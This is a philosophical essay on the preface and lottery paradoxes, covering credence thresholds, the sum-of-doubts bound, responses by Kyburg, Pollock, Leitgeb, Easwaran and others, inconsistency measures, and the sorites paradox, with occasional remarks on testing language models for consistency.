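If the statements are inconsistent, they cannot all be true, so the doubt on the left is 1. *The doubts in an inconsistent set therefore add up to at least 1.* Suppose also that the thinker's credence in each of the n statements is above a threshold t. Each doubt is then less than 1 − t, so the doubts add up to less than n × (1 − t). Since they also add up to at least 1, n must be greater than 1/(1 − t).

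| Every credence is above | Smallest possible inconsistent set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 statements |
| 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 101 |

(If belief needs a credence of *at least* 0.95, as on Kyburg's version of the rule, a set of 20 can be inconsistent.)

The sum of the doubts is the expected number of false statements in the set. An inconsistent set always contains at least one, so its doubts must sum to at least 1. For the thousand-ticket lottery the sum is exactly 1, because exactly one of the "this ticket loses" statements is false. For the book of 300 claims it is about 3.05, which is three expected mistakes plus the small chance that the preface is false.

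The doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts in its premises. Adams and Levine give this general result in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), and credit the proofs to earlier work by Adams and by Patrick Suppes. The result does not require the statements to be independent or to concern matters of chance. It holds for any credences that are probabilistically coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

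The same test applies to free will. Determinism, incompatibilism and the claim that we have free will cannot all be true, so a coherent thinker's doubts about them must add up to at least 1. A thinker with a credence of 0.95 in each has doubts that add up to only 0.15. If she keeps 0.95 in two of the claims, her credence in the third can be at most 0.1. The preface paradox does not excuse her, because at credences of 0.95 that pattern needs at least 20 beliefs and she has only three.

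An examiner must apply this test to the *minimal* inconsistent set. Adding 300 opinions about other subjects to the three free will claims can produce an inconsistent set whose doubts add up to more than 1, but it doesn't fix the problem with the three claims. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the credences are coherent. Someone who gives 0.4 to rain tomorrow and 0.4 to no rain passes because their doubts total 1.2, even though the two credences should add up to 1.

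Adams and Levine think real conflicts between beliefs mostly arise when somebody accepts a claim, then finds evidence against it and takes it back. So if a model affirms something early in a long conversation and denies it after hearing an objection, it may never have believed the whole inconsistent set at once.

They also show what the author can safely believe about her book as a whole. In one of their examples, 629 of a thousand people surveyed by telephone say they are Democrats. Each report is probable enough to accept alone, but "exactly 629 are Democrats" is a reckless conclusion because one wrong report could make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, since it would still be true if 29 reports were wrong.

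The same goes for the 300 claims. "At least 290 of my claims are true" is false only if the book contains 11 or more mistakes. The author expects three, so the chance of 11 or more is at most 3/11, or about 0.27, however the claims depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance is less than one in a thousand. She can therefore believe that her book contains mistakes and believe, more firmly, that nearly all of its claims are true.

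### Giving up the conjunction rule

The most popular response to both paradoxes is that the individual beliefs are fine and the problem comes only from combining them. Lissia and Sprenger list Kyburg, Richard Foley, David Christensen and Kenny Easwaran among the philosophers who reject the conjunction rule on these grounds. In the preface paradox, the author believes each of her 300 claims but is not obliged to believe that they are all true, which has a probability of 0.049.

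Christensen's best example involves three historians. Talbott (2005) retells it in a review that shares the title of Christensen's 2004 book, *Putting Logic in its Place*. Professor X thinks that his colleagues Y and Z are more careful than he is, that every earlier book in the field contained several mistakes, and that the new books by Y and Z contain some too. X has also just published a book. If he must believe whatever follows from his beliefs, he must believe that his own book is the only one in the history of the field without mistakes.

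Christensen then supposes that a Society for Historical Exactitude offers a large cash prize for any book in which nobody finds a mistake within a year. Under the conjunction rule, X would have to believe that he is about to win, and so turn down a good deal on a used car because he will soon be able to afford his dream car. I think this is a very strong argument against applying the rule without limit, and it does not depend on any particular threshold for belief.

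Someone who rejects the rule as a general principle can still combine a few beliefs at a time. Kyburg shows that if each of k statements has a probability of at most ε of being false, their conjunction has a probability of at most k × ε of being false. An author with a credence of 0.99 in each claim can therefore combine any four of them and keep a credence above 0.95 in the conjunction. For Kyburg, accepting a statement at 0.99 means treating it as true in decisions where the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is no more extreme than about 100 to 1. For two such statements together, the limit is about 50 to 1.

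Arguments in philosophy papers usually have few premises, so they can still work under this restriction. Adams and Levine remark that people who reason from two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. Losing the rule matters much more in a long chain of reasoning, where each step adds a little uncertainty.

But the conjunction rule is not the only rule that has to go. Lissia and Sprenger derive the same paradox from modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Take a book with only three claims. In propositional logic, "at least one of the three is false" is equivalent to this:

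If claim 1 is true, then, if claim 2 is true, claim 3 is false.

The author believes claim 1, so she infers by modus ponens that if claim 2 is true, claim 3 is false. She also believes claim 2, so she infers that claim 3 is false, which contradicts her belief in claim 3. She reaches this contradiction without joining any of her beliefs into a conjunction. For the book of 300 claims, the same steps lead her to believe that the last claim is false.

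Her credences show where the reasoning goes wrong. Her credence that at least one of the 300 claims is false is 0.951. One use of modus ponens leaves her with the statement that at least one of the other 299 is false, which has a credence of 0.9505. A second use lowers the credence to 0.94996, below the threshold of 0.95, and by the end it is 0.01. Anyone who gives up the conjunction rule because it lets small doubts accumulate should limit modus ponens for the same reason.

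Lissia and Sprenger would restrict both rules rather than reject them. They borrow the idea from conflicts between obligations and illustrate it with Laura, a perfectionist historian whose therapist tells her to leave one deliberate mistake in her book. She ought to report each claim correctly, but she also ought to get one wrong. On their account, high credence is sufficient but not necessary for rational belief.

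They also consider whether the author might accept the contradiction, as some philosophers would for the liar paradox or for vague words. They reply that this is hard to motivate for a plain historical claim, such as the claim that the Donation of Constantine is a fake. I think they are right, since nothing about the document is both true and false, and the historian is only unsure whether she got everything right.

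Makinson was more cautious about what his paradox had shown. He suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the *set* is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that she must change her beliefs to make the set rational, but he did not say which one she should change. According to Jacquette's *Logic of the Preface Paradox* (2008), *The preface paradox dissolved* also rejects the conjunction rule and holds that beliefs can be inconsistent without being contradictory.

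Christensen replaces consistency with probabilistic coherence, so that logic governs how confident we are rather than what we believe outright. Talbott objects that the preface paradox is a problem for this standard too. A colleague found a mistake in the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles presented. When Wiles produced a new proof a year later, it was sensible for him to be less confident in the theorem than in the premises he had derived it from, because he might have made another mistake. Coherence forbids this, since the conclusion of a valid proof can't be less probable than its premises taken together. A coherent thinker would have been sure of the theorem all along. The sum-of-doubts test is therefore fair for short, obvious conflicts, but much less fair for conflicts that would take a mathematician years to find.

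### Refusing to believe that a ticket will lose

Other philosophers deny that the ticket buyer should believe her ticket will lose. Dana Nelkin, in a paper from 2000, argued that purely statistical grounds cannot justify this belief, however small the chance of winning. A person who reads the winning number in a newspaper can believe that her ticket lost, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a thousand, because what she read is connected to the draw, whereas before the draw she has only the odds. Timothy Williamson and others reach a similar conclusion because they hold that we should believe, or at least flatly assert, only what we know, and nobody knows before the draw that a given ticket will lose.

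This fits how people talk. It is natural to say "your ticket will almost certainly lose" and a bit odd to say "your ticket will lose". On this view, the model asked about 25 theories of consciousness should say that each is *probably* false, which would make its 25 answers consistent.

The drawback is that confidence alone no longer determines belief. I believe that my car is where I parked it, although a few cars are stolen in my city every day and I haven't checked on mine. If statistical grounds are not enough to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, it's unclear why I may believe that my car hasn't been stolen.

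The view is also less helpful with the preface. The author based her 300 claims on reading the documents, but her belief in the preface rests on a track record. A strict ban on statistical grounds might therefore rule out the belief that seemed most sensible. The knowledge-based version handles this case better. The 301 statements cannot all be true, and nobody can know something false, so at least one of her beliefs falls short of the standard. But she cannot tell which one, so the standard gives her no guidance.

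John Pollock wanted to treat the preface and the lottery differently, using a principle he called *collective defeat*. As Doerpmund sets it out, if we have equally good independent reasons for every member of a minimal inconsistent set, and nothing else is wrong with those reasons, none of the members is justified. In the lottery, we have equally good reasons to think each ticket will lose, so we should not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

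In the preface paradox, the same rule would require the author to give up her belief in every claim in her book. The rest of us would have to give up our conclusions in the same way, because anyone who draws more than a thousand conclusions at 99.9 per cent confidence has reason to think that at least one of them is wrong.

Pollock resolves the preface paradox by looking at how the statements bear on one another. Learning that one lottery ticket has lost makes each remaining ticket more likely to win, so the statements "this ticket loses" count against one another. Confirming some of the claims in a book, by contrast, makes a mistake somewhere in it less likely, and may make the remaining claims more credible. In the book of 300 claims, if the author takes 299 of them as true, the probability that the book contains a mistake falls from 0.951 to 0.01. Pollock concludes that the author's reason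 for believing the book contains a mistake is defeated, and that she may believe every claim in it, and even that all of them are true.

This conclusion is strange because the author would believe that her book has no errors, which has a probability of 0.049, and reject the claim that it has at least one, which has a probability of 0.951.

The distinction between the two cases is also fragile. As Kyburg reports, Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld showed that many state and provincial lotteries support the paradox even though their tickets are independent. In a lottery where buyers choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million possible choices. If buyers choose at random, one ticket's losing doesn't change the chance that another loses. With 42 million tickets sold, the expected number of winning tickets is about three, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent. The figures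 for mistakes in the book of 300 claims are nearly the same, so a lottery can have the structure of the preface case.

Doerpmund attacks the rule from the other side, with a lottery of a million tickets in which one draw in a hundred has no winner. The tickets still count against one another, as in an ordinary lottery. But given that all the tickets except one lose, the probability that there is a winner falls from 0.99 to about 0.0001, because a draw with no winner is then far more likely than a win for the last ticket. By Pollock's reasoning, this defeats our grounds for believing that somebody will win, and we should conclude that every ticket will lose, even though the chance of that is only one in a hundred. Doerpmund shows that one can defeat any uncertain claim this way by dividing it into enough unlikely alternatives, so Pollock's system accepts no uncertain claims.

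Korb, in *The Collapse of Collective Defeat*, had tried a simpler version of this argument. Suppose tomorrow is 95 per cent likely to be dry. We can divide dry and wet days into many detailed kinds of weather, all equally unlikely. Exactly one kind will occur, so collective defeat stops us from ruling out any of them. But believing that tomorrow will be dry would rule out all the wet kinds, so apparently we can't believe that either. Doerpmund replies that if our belief in a dry day is justified, it already excludes the wet kinds, and the real minimal inconsistent set contains only the dry ones.

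Doerpmund sees a way to repair Pollock's system. We could refuse to take it as given that 999,999 tickets all lose, because such a long conjunction is improbable. But this repair would erase the difference between the lottery and the preface, and the author would again be unable to believe anything in her book.

### Separating the evidence

Jacquette thinks the preface paradox was never much of a paradox. The author is confident in her book because she checked it carefully, but she expects mistakes because of her experience with other books. If she includes the evidence in each claim, they become "given my checking, the book is probably free of error" and "given my experience, the book probably contains errors". These claims are consistent, and she can even join them into one statement.

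He draws a comparison with a country whose voters usually alternate between liberal and conservative governments. Given that history, the next prime minister will probably be a conservative, but given today's exit polls, the next prime minister probably won't be. If the evidence for each forecast is left unstated, the two contradict each other, and by explosion any claim follows from them, including that God exists.

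The labels are good practice, and when a model gives two different probabilities for the same claim, an examiner should first ask whether it relied on different evidence each time. But the author still has to decide what she thinks given everything she knows. Jacquette concedes that a single probability based on all the evidence brings the paradox back. He expects the evidence of past mistakes to prevail, because one slip in a long text makes the book imperfect.

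Jacquette's version of the paradox also differs from Makinson's. His author believes both that the whole book is probably free of error and that it probably isn't. By the sum of doubts, two contradictory statements cannot both have a credence above 0.5, so this author has made a mistake, and separating the evidence is a sensible way to find it. Makinson's author believes 300 separate claims but never that the whole book is free of error, so she can keep her credence in all of them, and in the preface, on the total evidence.

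The same difference answers Jacquette's objection to giving up the conjunction rule. He asks why the two beliefs are not "already alarmingly paradoxical" before anyone joins them. His two beliefs are, but the arithmetic gives us reason not to be alarmed by the 301 beliefs.

### Keeping the beliefs consistent

The remaining proposals keep the conjunction rule and consistency but change the conditions for belief so that the paradoxes cannot arise. An easy way to do this is to accept probable statements one at a time and stop when the next would cause an inconsistency. Kyburg points out that the result depends on where one starts. Someone who begins with ticket 1 will accept that tickets 1 to 999 lose and must then conclude that ticket 1,000 wins, while someone who begins with ticket 1,000 will name a different winner. If a model were trained to avoid contradictions this way, its views would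 depend on the order of the examiner's questions.

Keith Lehrer proposed in 1975 that we accept a statement only if it is more probable than every statement that conflicts with it. In a fair lottery, this rules out believing that any particular ticket will lose. Kyburg replies with a slightly unfair lottery in which no two tickets have the same chance. We can accept that the least likely ticket will lose. Taking that as given, we can accept the same of the next least likely, and so on, until we believe that the most likely ticket will win, even though its chance may be barely more than one in a thousand.

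In later work Lehrer suggested that a person might reasonably decline to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false. As Doerpmund describes the idea, someone who aims to accept every truth and no falsehood is certain to fail if she accepts that one of her beliefs is false. That aim may be a good one, but it doesn't weaken the author's evidence that her book contains a mistake.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, from the 2010s, is the most careful attempt to keep both the conjunction rule and a version of the threshold view. Leitgeb holds that a rational person's beliefs, taken together, must be more likely true than not, and must remain so whenever she learns something compatible with them. The conjunction rule holds because this test applies to all her beliefs at once. The threshold, however, depends on her credences and on the possibilities she is distinguishing.

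In the lottery, suppose I believe that ticket 1 will lose, and then I learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This information is compatible with my belief, but it lowers the probability that ticket 1 loses to one half. The belief was not stable, so I should not have held it, and the same applies to all the other tickets.

The result is worse for the book, because its author has the same credence in all 300 claims and so must believe either all of them or none. If she believes them all, the conjunction rule requires her to believe their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.049, far below one half. So she must believe none of them, even though she is 99 per cent sure of each.

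Leitgeb answers that rational belief depends on the question a person is considering. If the author is considering only whether claim 17 is true, there are two possibilities, and she can rationally believe the claim because its probability is 0.99. If she is considering all 300 claims at once, she cannot. She might affirm claim 17 when an editor asks about it alone, then decline to vouch for it when the editor shows her the whole list. On Leitgeb's theory both replies are rational, although her credence in the claim is 0.99 each time.

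## Deciding whether an inconsistent set may be kept

Pollock, Lehrer and Leitgeb changed the conditions for belief so that a rational person's beliefs would stay consistent. Those changes are worth making only if rationality requires consistency, and inconsistency might be only a useful sign of error. An accountant whose books don't balance knows that at least one entry is wrong. If she can't find it, changing some other entry to make the totals agree would leave her with two wrong entries and no sign that anything was wrong.

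Niko Kolodny takes the second view. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks that what matters is having beliefs that are true, or probable on the evidence, and avoiding beliefs that are false or improbable. A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false, so Kolodny concludes that there is no reason to be consistent as such. Other philosophers are convinced that we ought to be consistent but admit that they cannot find a satisfactory argument for it.

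### Scoring beliefs by their truth

If only truth matters, we can ask what someone who cared about nothing else would believe. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines such a person. She has just written a book and is in the same position as Makinson's author. She gains R points for every true belief and loses W points for every false one, while a statement she doesn't believe earns her nothing. If a statement p has probability P(p), the expected score for believing it is

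R × P(p) − W × (1 − P(p))

This is more than zero, the score for not believing p, exactly when

P(p) > W/(R + W)

If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. With this formula, defenders of the threshold view can justify a particular threshold by how much the thinker minds being wrong compared with how much she wants to be right. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) presents a later version of the argument by Kevin Dorst and traces the idea to Carl Hempel in 1962.

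Dr. Truthlove scores each belief separately and gets no bonus for consistency, so her expected score is highest when she believes every statement above the threshold, even if those statements cannot all be true. In the book of 300 claims, each claim has a probability of 0.99 and adds 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80 to her expected score. The preface has a probability of 0.951 and adds about 0.02. She could become consistent by giving up the preface or any one claim, but either would lower her expected score. The preface adds so little only because 0.951 is barely above the threshold. In a book of 500 such claims, it would add 0.87, more than any single claim.

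### What replaces consistency

Easwaran doesn't want to assume that Dr. Truthlove has numerical credences, so he compares belief sets without using them. One belief set *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. He requires a belief set that no other set dominates, and calls this requirement Strong Coherence.

Probabilities are used only to prove that a set meets the requirement. Suppose some assignment of probabilities gives every possible situation a chance above zero, and Dr. Truthlove believes exactly the statements whose probability is above W/(R + W). Her set then has the highest expected score on that assignment. A set that dominated hers would have a higher expected score, so no set dominates hers.

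The requirement still rules out believing both p and its negation if W is greater than R, because the believer gains R and loses W whichever is true and would do better to believe neither. It also rules out believing p but not q when p implies q, because replacing p with q would never leave the believer worse off, and would leave her better off if q were true and p false. A coherent thinker therefore believes whatever follows from any *one* of her beliefs, though not whatever follows from several together. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) makes the same distinction for the lottery. If someone asks whether a given ticket will win, the answer is a flat "no". If they ask whether two given tickets will both lose, the answer is "I don't know", followed by the probability.

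An inconsistent set can pass. A detective knows that exactly one of three suspects stole a painting, but not which, and she believes of each suspect that he didn't do it. Two of these beliefs are true and one is false. If a true belief earns R points and a false one loses W, she scores 2R − W whoever the thief is. With R = 1 and W = 1.5, she gets half a point, whereas suspending judgment about all three suspects would get her nothing.

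If a false belief loses 3 points, though, the first detective is certain to lose a point and should have suspended judgment. The same reasoning works for inconsistent sets of any size. At least one of the n beliefs is false, so together they score at most (n − 1) × R − W, which is negative whenever n is less than 1 + W/R. This equals 1/(1 − t), where t is the threshold W/(R + W), so it is the same limit that adding up the doubts gave, but deriving it this way requires no credences. When W is 19 times R, any inconsistent set of fewer than 20 beliefs is sure to lose points. Easwaran says only that consistency is "perhaps" a requirement for small sets, but his scoring rule determines how small they must be.

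The test is easy to pass. Easwaran points out that a thinker could pick one possible situation at random and believe everything that would be true in it. No other set would dominate hers, because hers gets the maximum score if her guess is right. A model that chose hard determinism by tossing a coin, and then formed opinions on everything else to match, would also pass.

Carr (2017), in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, doubts that a love of truth supports rules of this kind. Suppose a scientist could get a grant only by talking herself into one falsehood, and the grant would lead her to a thousand truths. If she wanted only to end up with true beliefs, she would adopt the falsehood. But the rule against dominated belief sets does not count what adopting a belief would lead to. Carr argues that the aim of truth could motivate only rules that count these consequences. She also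 rejects the suggestion that the dominance rule gets its authority from logic.

### The case for requiring consistency

Suppose a critic shows a utilitarian that her principles contradict her judgment about the sheriff who hangs an innocent man. She might reply that every thoughtful person has inconsistent beliefs. If that reply were always acceptable, neither a proof by contradiction nor an argument with Socrates would ever require anyone to change their mind. Talbott discusses a general form of this worry, the Argument Argument, according to which anyone who gives up the consistency requirement must explain what deductive arguments are for.

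Christensen answers that arguments still limit how confident we can coherently be. If a claim contradicts four premises that each deserve a credence of 0.99, the claim deserves at most 0.04. If it takes sixty such premises to produce the contradiction, the limit is 0.60 and the refutation has hardly any force. Mathematicians can use long proofs by contradiction because their axioms are almost certain. Philosophers' refutations are mostly short, so the utilitarian can't dismiss the critic's argument.

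Talbott replies that Christensen has moved the consistency requirement rather than abolished it. We deduce the rule that the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises from the laws of probability. No one can fully meet the new requirement either. Talbott imagines a psychologist called Amos who accepts all the evidence that people's credences break the laws of probability, yet insists that his own never do. He is as absurd as an author who claims that her book is perfect. Under a more modest theory that Talbott mentions, people would have to respect only the short and simple consequences of those laws. Someone who was nearly certain of all three free will claims would still fall short.

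Many plans work well without a single picture of the world, which weakens another argument for consistency, that plans seem to need one. An airline manager who sells 102 tickets for 100 seats might be 95 per cent sure, for each passenger, that he will turn up, and also sure that somebody won't. Her plan depends on the second belief, and if the passengers behave independently she will run short of seats only about three times in a hundred. A plan with a few essential steps does require confidence in all of them at once. A wedding, for example, needs both the couple and the registrar to turn up, and if each of the three is 95 per cent likely to be there, it has an 86 per cent chance of going ahead.

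The remaining argument against keeping an inconsistent set is explosion, the rule in classical logic that anything can be inferred from inconsistent beliefs. Makinson answers "yes", "no" and "in between" on whether a thinker with such beliefs risks inferring anything at all. She does if she applies the whole of classical logic to enough of them. If she never combines two beliefs, she avoids the risk but gives up many useful conclusions.

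His own proposal is to treat conjunction as a *lossy* rule, like the compression of a digital photograph. Each use loses a little, and a sharp picture can stand several rounds. He contrasts it with the rule that lets us add conditions to what we already accept. It is very probable that a given bird flies, but if we add that the bird is a penguin, the probability drops to zero in one step. Conjunction can't do that to two statements that are each more probable than not. (Paraconsistent logic offers a different way out, by rejecting explosion itself.)

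### Whether coherence matters in itself

Believing both that it is raining and that it isn't seems irrational. Kolodny's explanation, as Easwaran reports it, is that the evidence can support at most one of the two, so anyone who believes both has a belief that her evidence doesn't support. We need no extra rule against the combination. On this view the writer of the 300 claims has done nothing wrong, since she has good evidence for each claim and for the preface. If a thinker is nearly certain of all three free will claims, her fault is holding whichever belief goes beyond the evidence, and the inconsistency is only a sign of that fault.

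*What (in)coherence is not* (Fink 2022) summarises the account of Alex Worsnip, who defends coherence as a standard of its own. On this account, two or more attitudes are incoherent if and only if, necessarily, anyone who had them would be disposed to give one up under full transparency, which roughly means seeing clearly what all her attitudes were. The preface writer sees clearly what she believes and feels no need to give any of it up, so her beliefs seem coherent in this sense even though they are inconsistent.

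So the two philosophers may well agree about the preface. They disagree about a thinker who has strong evidence for A and weak evidence for B, sees that A and B conflict, and drops A. For Kolodny, she has gained nothing and lost a well-supported belief, while Worsnip can say that she has become more coherent but less responsive to her evidence. Kolodny's verdict is more useful for designing a penalty for inconsistency, because a model that drops the wrong claim would escape it completely.

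Fink objects that Worsnip's account doesn't cover every combination of attitudes, and that it implies a person can be incoherent just by having a single attitude. The account would also be hard to use as a test for language models, because a model that backs down whenever a user challenges it would give up a claim from almost any set, whether or not the claims conflicted.

### Makinson's two criteria

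In practice, people who find an inconsistency have to decide what to do about it. Makinson suggests that a person may keep a set she knows to be inconsistent when two conditions hold together:

1. The number of statements involved is large. Strictly, this means that the *smallest* inconsistent subset is large.
2. Removing the inconsistency, by giving up beliefs or revising them, would cost a lot.

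The writer who made the 300 claims could remove her inconsistency in three ways. She could drop the preface, though all her experience of books supports it. She could cut claims until she was sure that no errors remained, but at 99 per cent confidence per claim, she could keep only five and still be 95 per cent sure of them all. Or she could check everything again, but to be 95 per cent sure of all 300 claims, she would have to reduce the chance of error in each from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,800. Makinson recommends checking for as long as the burden is bearable. That burden includes the other work she could have done with the time.

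In the lottery case, the only alternative is to suspend judgment about every ticket until the draw. This can do harm. Makinson gives the example of a friend who is ruining himself by buying tickets. Someone who won't believe that the friend's tickets will lose may say nothing and hope that one of them wins.

He acknowledges that the first criterion has no natural cut-off. The case for tolerance is convincing for a lottery with a million tickets but not for one with a dozen. Any exact boundary would be partly a convention, like statisticians' significance levels. But once we fix a threshold for belief, the sum of the doubts does set a minimum.

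The second criterion is harder to apply to philosophy. Makinson considers giving up beliefs, suspending them or checking them again, but a philosopher can also keep a claim and become less sure of it. For someone nearly certain of all three free will claims, becoming less sure is probably the least drastic repair.

### Degrees of inconsistency

If small inconsistent sets are worse than large ones, it would help to measure how inconsistent a set is. In 2002 the logician Kevin Knight proposed measuring this by the highest probability that we can give to *every* statement in the set at the same time. A consistent set scores 1, because all its statements can be given probability 1, and a set that contains a self-contradictory statement scores 0.

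For a minimal inconsistent set of n statements, the score is (n − 1)/n. In a minimal set, each statement could be the only false one, which gives n possible situations. If each situation has a probability of 1/n, each statement has a probability of 1 − 1/n, because it is false in only one of them. No assignment can give every statement a higher probability, because their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. The three free will claims therefore score 0.67, and the 301 statements of the book and its preface score 0.997.

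*Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) relates this kind of measure to one that counts situations, defined as the smallest number of situations needed for each statement to be true in at least one of them, minus 1. The free will claims need two situations, for example one where determinism and incompatibilism are true and one where people act freely. The lottery with a thousand tickets also needs only two, because each "this ticket loses" statement is true when ticket 1 wins or when ticket 2 wins. Both sets score 1, so an examiner who wants to tell a philosophical puzzle from a lottery should use Knight's measure.

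Rafiee Rad (2022), in *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies*, uses Knight's work to repair inconsistent premises. He treats the inconsistency as uncertainty and looks for the least uncertain version of the premises that is probabilistically coherent. For the three free will claims, the natural result is a probability of two thirds each, so none of them is rejected.

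Other measures start from credences and build on an argument by James Joyce. In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams thinks this argument offers a plausible explanation of why consistency is valuable. Someone might have a credence of 0.4 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. A common measure of inaccuracy squares each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one) and adds the results. This person's inaccuracy is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.5, it would be 0.50 either way. Joyce showed that something similar holds for any credences that break the laws of probability. Daoust distinguishes a strong reading of such arguments, on which they show that we ought to be consistent, from a weaker one.

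De Bona and Staffel (2022), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, extend the argument to people who are merely closer to coherence than they were. They show that, on suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's credences more accurate. *Certain* ways is an important qualification, as the free will claims illustrate. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in each, and exactly one of them is false:

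| Credences in the three claims | Inaccuracy if the third is false | Inaccuracy if the first or second is false | Average, if each is equally likely to be the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 (incoherent) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 (coherent) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 (coherent) | 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.15 |

Lowering all three credences to two thirds improves accuracy no matter which claim is false, and improves it more if two or three are false. Abandoning the third claim improves accuracy a great deal if that claim is the false one. But someone who abandons a claim without any idea which is false will on average end up less accurate than if she had stayed incoherent. A consistency penalty that accepts any repair can therefore make a model's credences less accurate.

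Betting gives another reason to want less incoherence. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes Julia Staffel's argument, from her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, that incoherent people can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that is sure to make them more accurate and also reduces how much a bookmaker could take from them. Konek thinks the argument needs a small amendment. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of the three free will claims should be willing to pay 95p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true. Three tickets cost her £2.85 and at most two can pay out, so she is sure to lose at least 85p. That is the amount by which her doubts, which total 0.15, fall short of 1. At a credence of 0.8 in each claim she would lose at least 40p, and at two thirds she would have no certain loss.

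### Puzzles with three to five claims

Most well-known puzzles in philosophy consist of only a few claims. The problem of free will has three. A common version of the mind-body problem has four: the body is physical, the mind is not, the two affect each other, and physical and non-physical things never affect each other. One version of the problem of evil has five: God is all-powerful, God is all-knowing, God is perfectly good, evil exists, and a perfectly good being removes every evil that it knows about and can remove.

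The doubts in an inconsistent set of n claims add up to at least 1, so the average credence in those claims can be at most (n − 1)/n.

| Claims in the puzzle | Highest average credence | Highest credence in the last claim if the others are at 0.95 | Believing them all can score above zero only if a false belief costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 2 true beliefs |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 true beliefs |
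| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 true beliefs |

Someone can coherently lean towards every claim in one of these puzzles. If a credence of 0.6 counts as belief, she can believe all three free will claims. But she can't coherently be confident of them all, and the preface paradox doesn't justify such confidence, because it depends on small doubts adding up over many claims. A philosopher can be confident of each claim in her book about free will and still say in its preface that the book surely contains mistakes.

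The list of claims does need to be complete. People often state the problem of evil with only the first four claims and take the fifth for granted. Many religious believers would reject the fifth because they think God might allow some evils for the sake of a greater good. A believer can be 95 per cent sure of each of the first four claims and still be coherent, provided she is no more than 20 per cent sure of the fifth. An examiner who treated the first four alone as an inconsistent set would penalise a model for holding this ordinary religious view.

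## Handling vague terms: the sorites

A philosopher can write the heap argument as three claims or as about a thousand, and the doubts about those claims add up to very different totals in the two versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the argument to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and the name "sorites" to *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

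The long version starts with a pile of 1,000 grains of sand and takes them away one at a time:

- 1,000 grains make a heap.
- If 1,000 grains make a heap, 999 grains do.
- If 999 grains make a heap, 998 grains do.
- (and so on, down to) If 2 grains make a heap, 1 grain does.
- 1 grain does not make a heap.

The 999 steps and the claims at the two ends make 1,001 claims. Anyone who accepts the first claim and every step can apply modus ponens 999 times and conclude that one grain is a heap.

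The short version replaces all the steps with a general claim:

- 1,000 grains make a heap.
- Taking away a single grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap.
- 1 grain does not make a heap.

Each version is a minimal inconsistent set, and most people would accept every claim in both. People rely on similar general claims in daily life, such as that one chocolate makes no difference to a dieter's weight, or that an unwelcome task can always wait another day.

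### A thousand small doubts or one false claim

Suppose a speaker is certain about both ends of the series, and also certain that if some number of grains is too few for a heap, any smaller number is too. In classical logic, exactly one of the 999 steps then fails, the one that takes a grain from the smallest heap. She doesn't know which step that is, just as someone holding every ticket in a lottery doesn't know which one will win. If she thinks every step equally likely to fail, her doubt in each is 1/999 and her credence in each is about 0.999. Her doubts add up to 1, the minimum for an inconsistent set.

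A more realistic speaker might be sure that 110 grains are enough and that 10 are not. That leaves only 100 steps in doubt. She can have a credence of 0.99 in each of them and be certain of the other 899.

The general claim is true only if all 999 steps are true. At least one of them certainly fails, so her credence in the general claim must be 0, however she spreads her doubts over the steps. Being slightly unsure about the two ends can raise it only slightly. It can be at most the sum of her doubts about the ends, so if she has a credence of 0.99 in each, the limit is 0.02.

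The defence that worked for the preface covers the long version of the sorites, which states each step separately, but not the short version, which replaces the steps with one general claim. Makinson's first criterion for keeping an inconsistent set was that it be large. The long version meets it with 1,001 claims, but the short version has only three. On Kevin Knight's measure, where a consistent set scores 1, the long version scores 0.999 and the short version 0.67, the same as the three free will claims.

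Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, argues that this difference undermines the comparison between the two paradoxes. An author believes each claim in her book but doesn't believe that they are all true. An ordinary speaker believes both the steps and the general claim, and probably believes the steps because of the general claim. Hardly anyone has thought about the step from 612 grains to 611. A speaker who is asked about it will say that one grain is too little to matter, which is equally a reason to believe the general claim.

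Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, spell out this dependence for a line of men whose heights rise from 1.2 to 2.2 metres in one-millimetre steps. To establish that if one man is short, the next is too, we need the principle that a millimetre never makes the difference between being short and not being short, and a measurement showing that the two men differ by a millimetre.

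So two people can both have a credence of 0.999 in every step for different reasons. One is unsure where the boundary lies and has the same excuse as the lottery ticket buyer. The other thinks there is no boundary, and has derived all 999 steps from that general claim, which has a classical probability of 0. To tell them apart, an examiner can ask whether some particular number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap. The coherent answer is "Yes, but I have no idea which", but most people want to say no.

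### Which claim to give up

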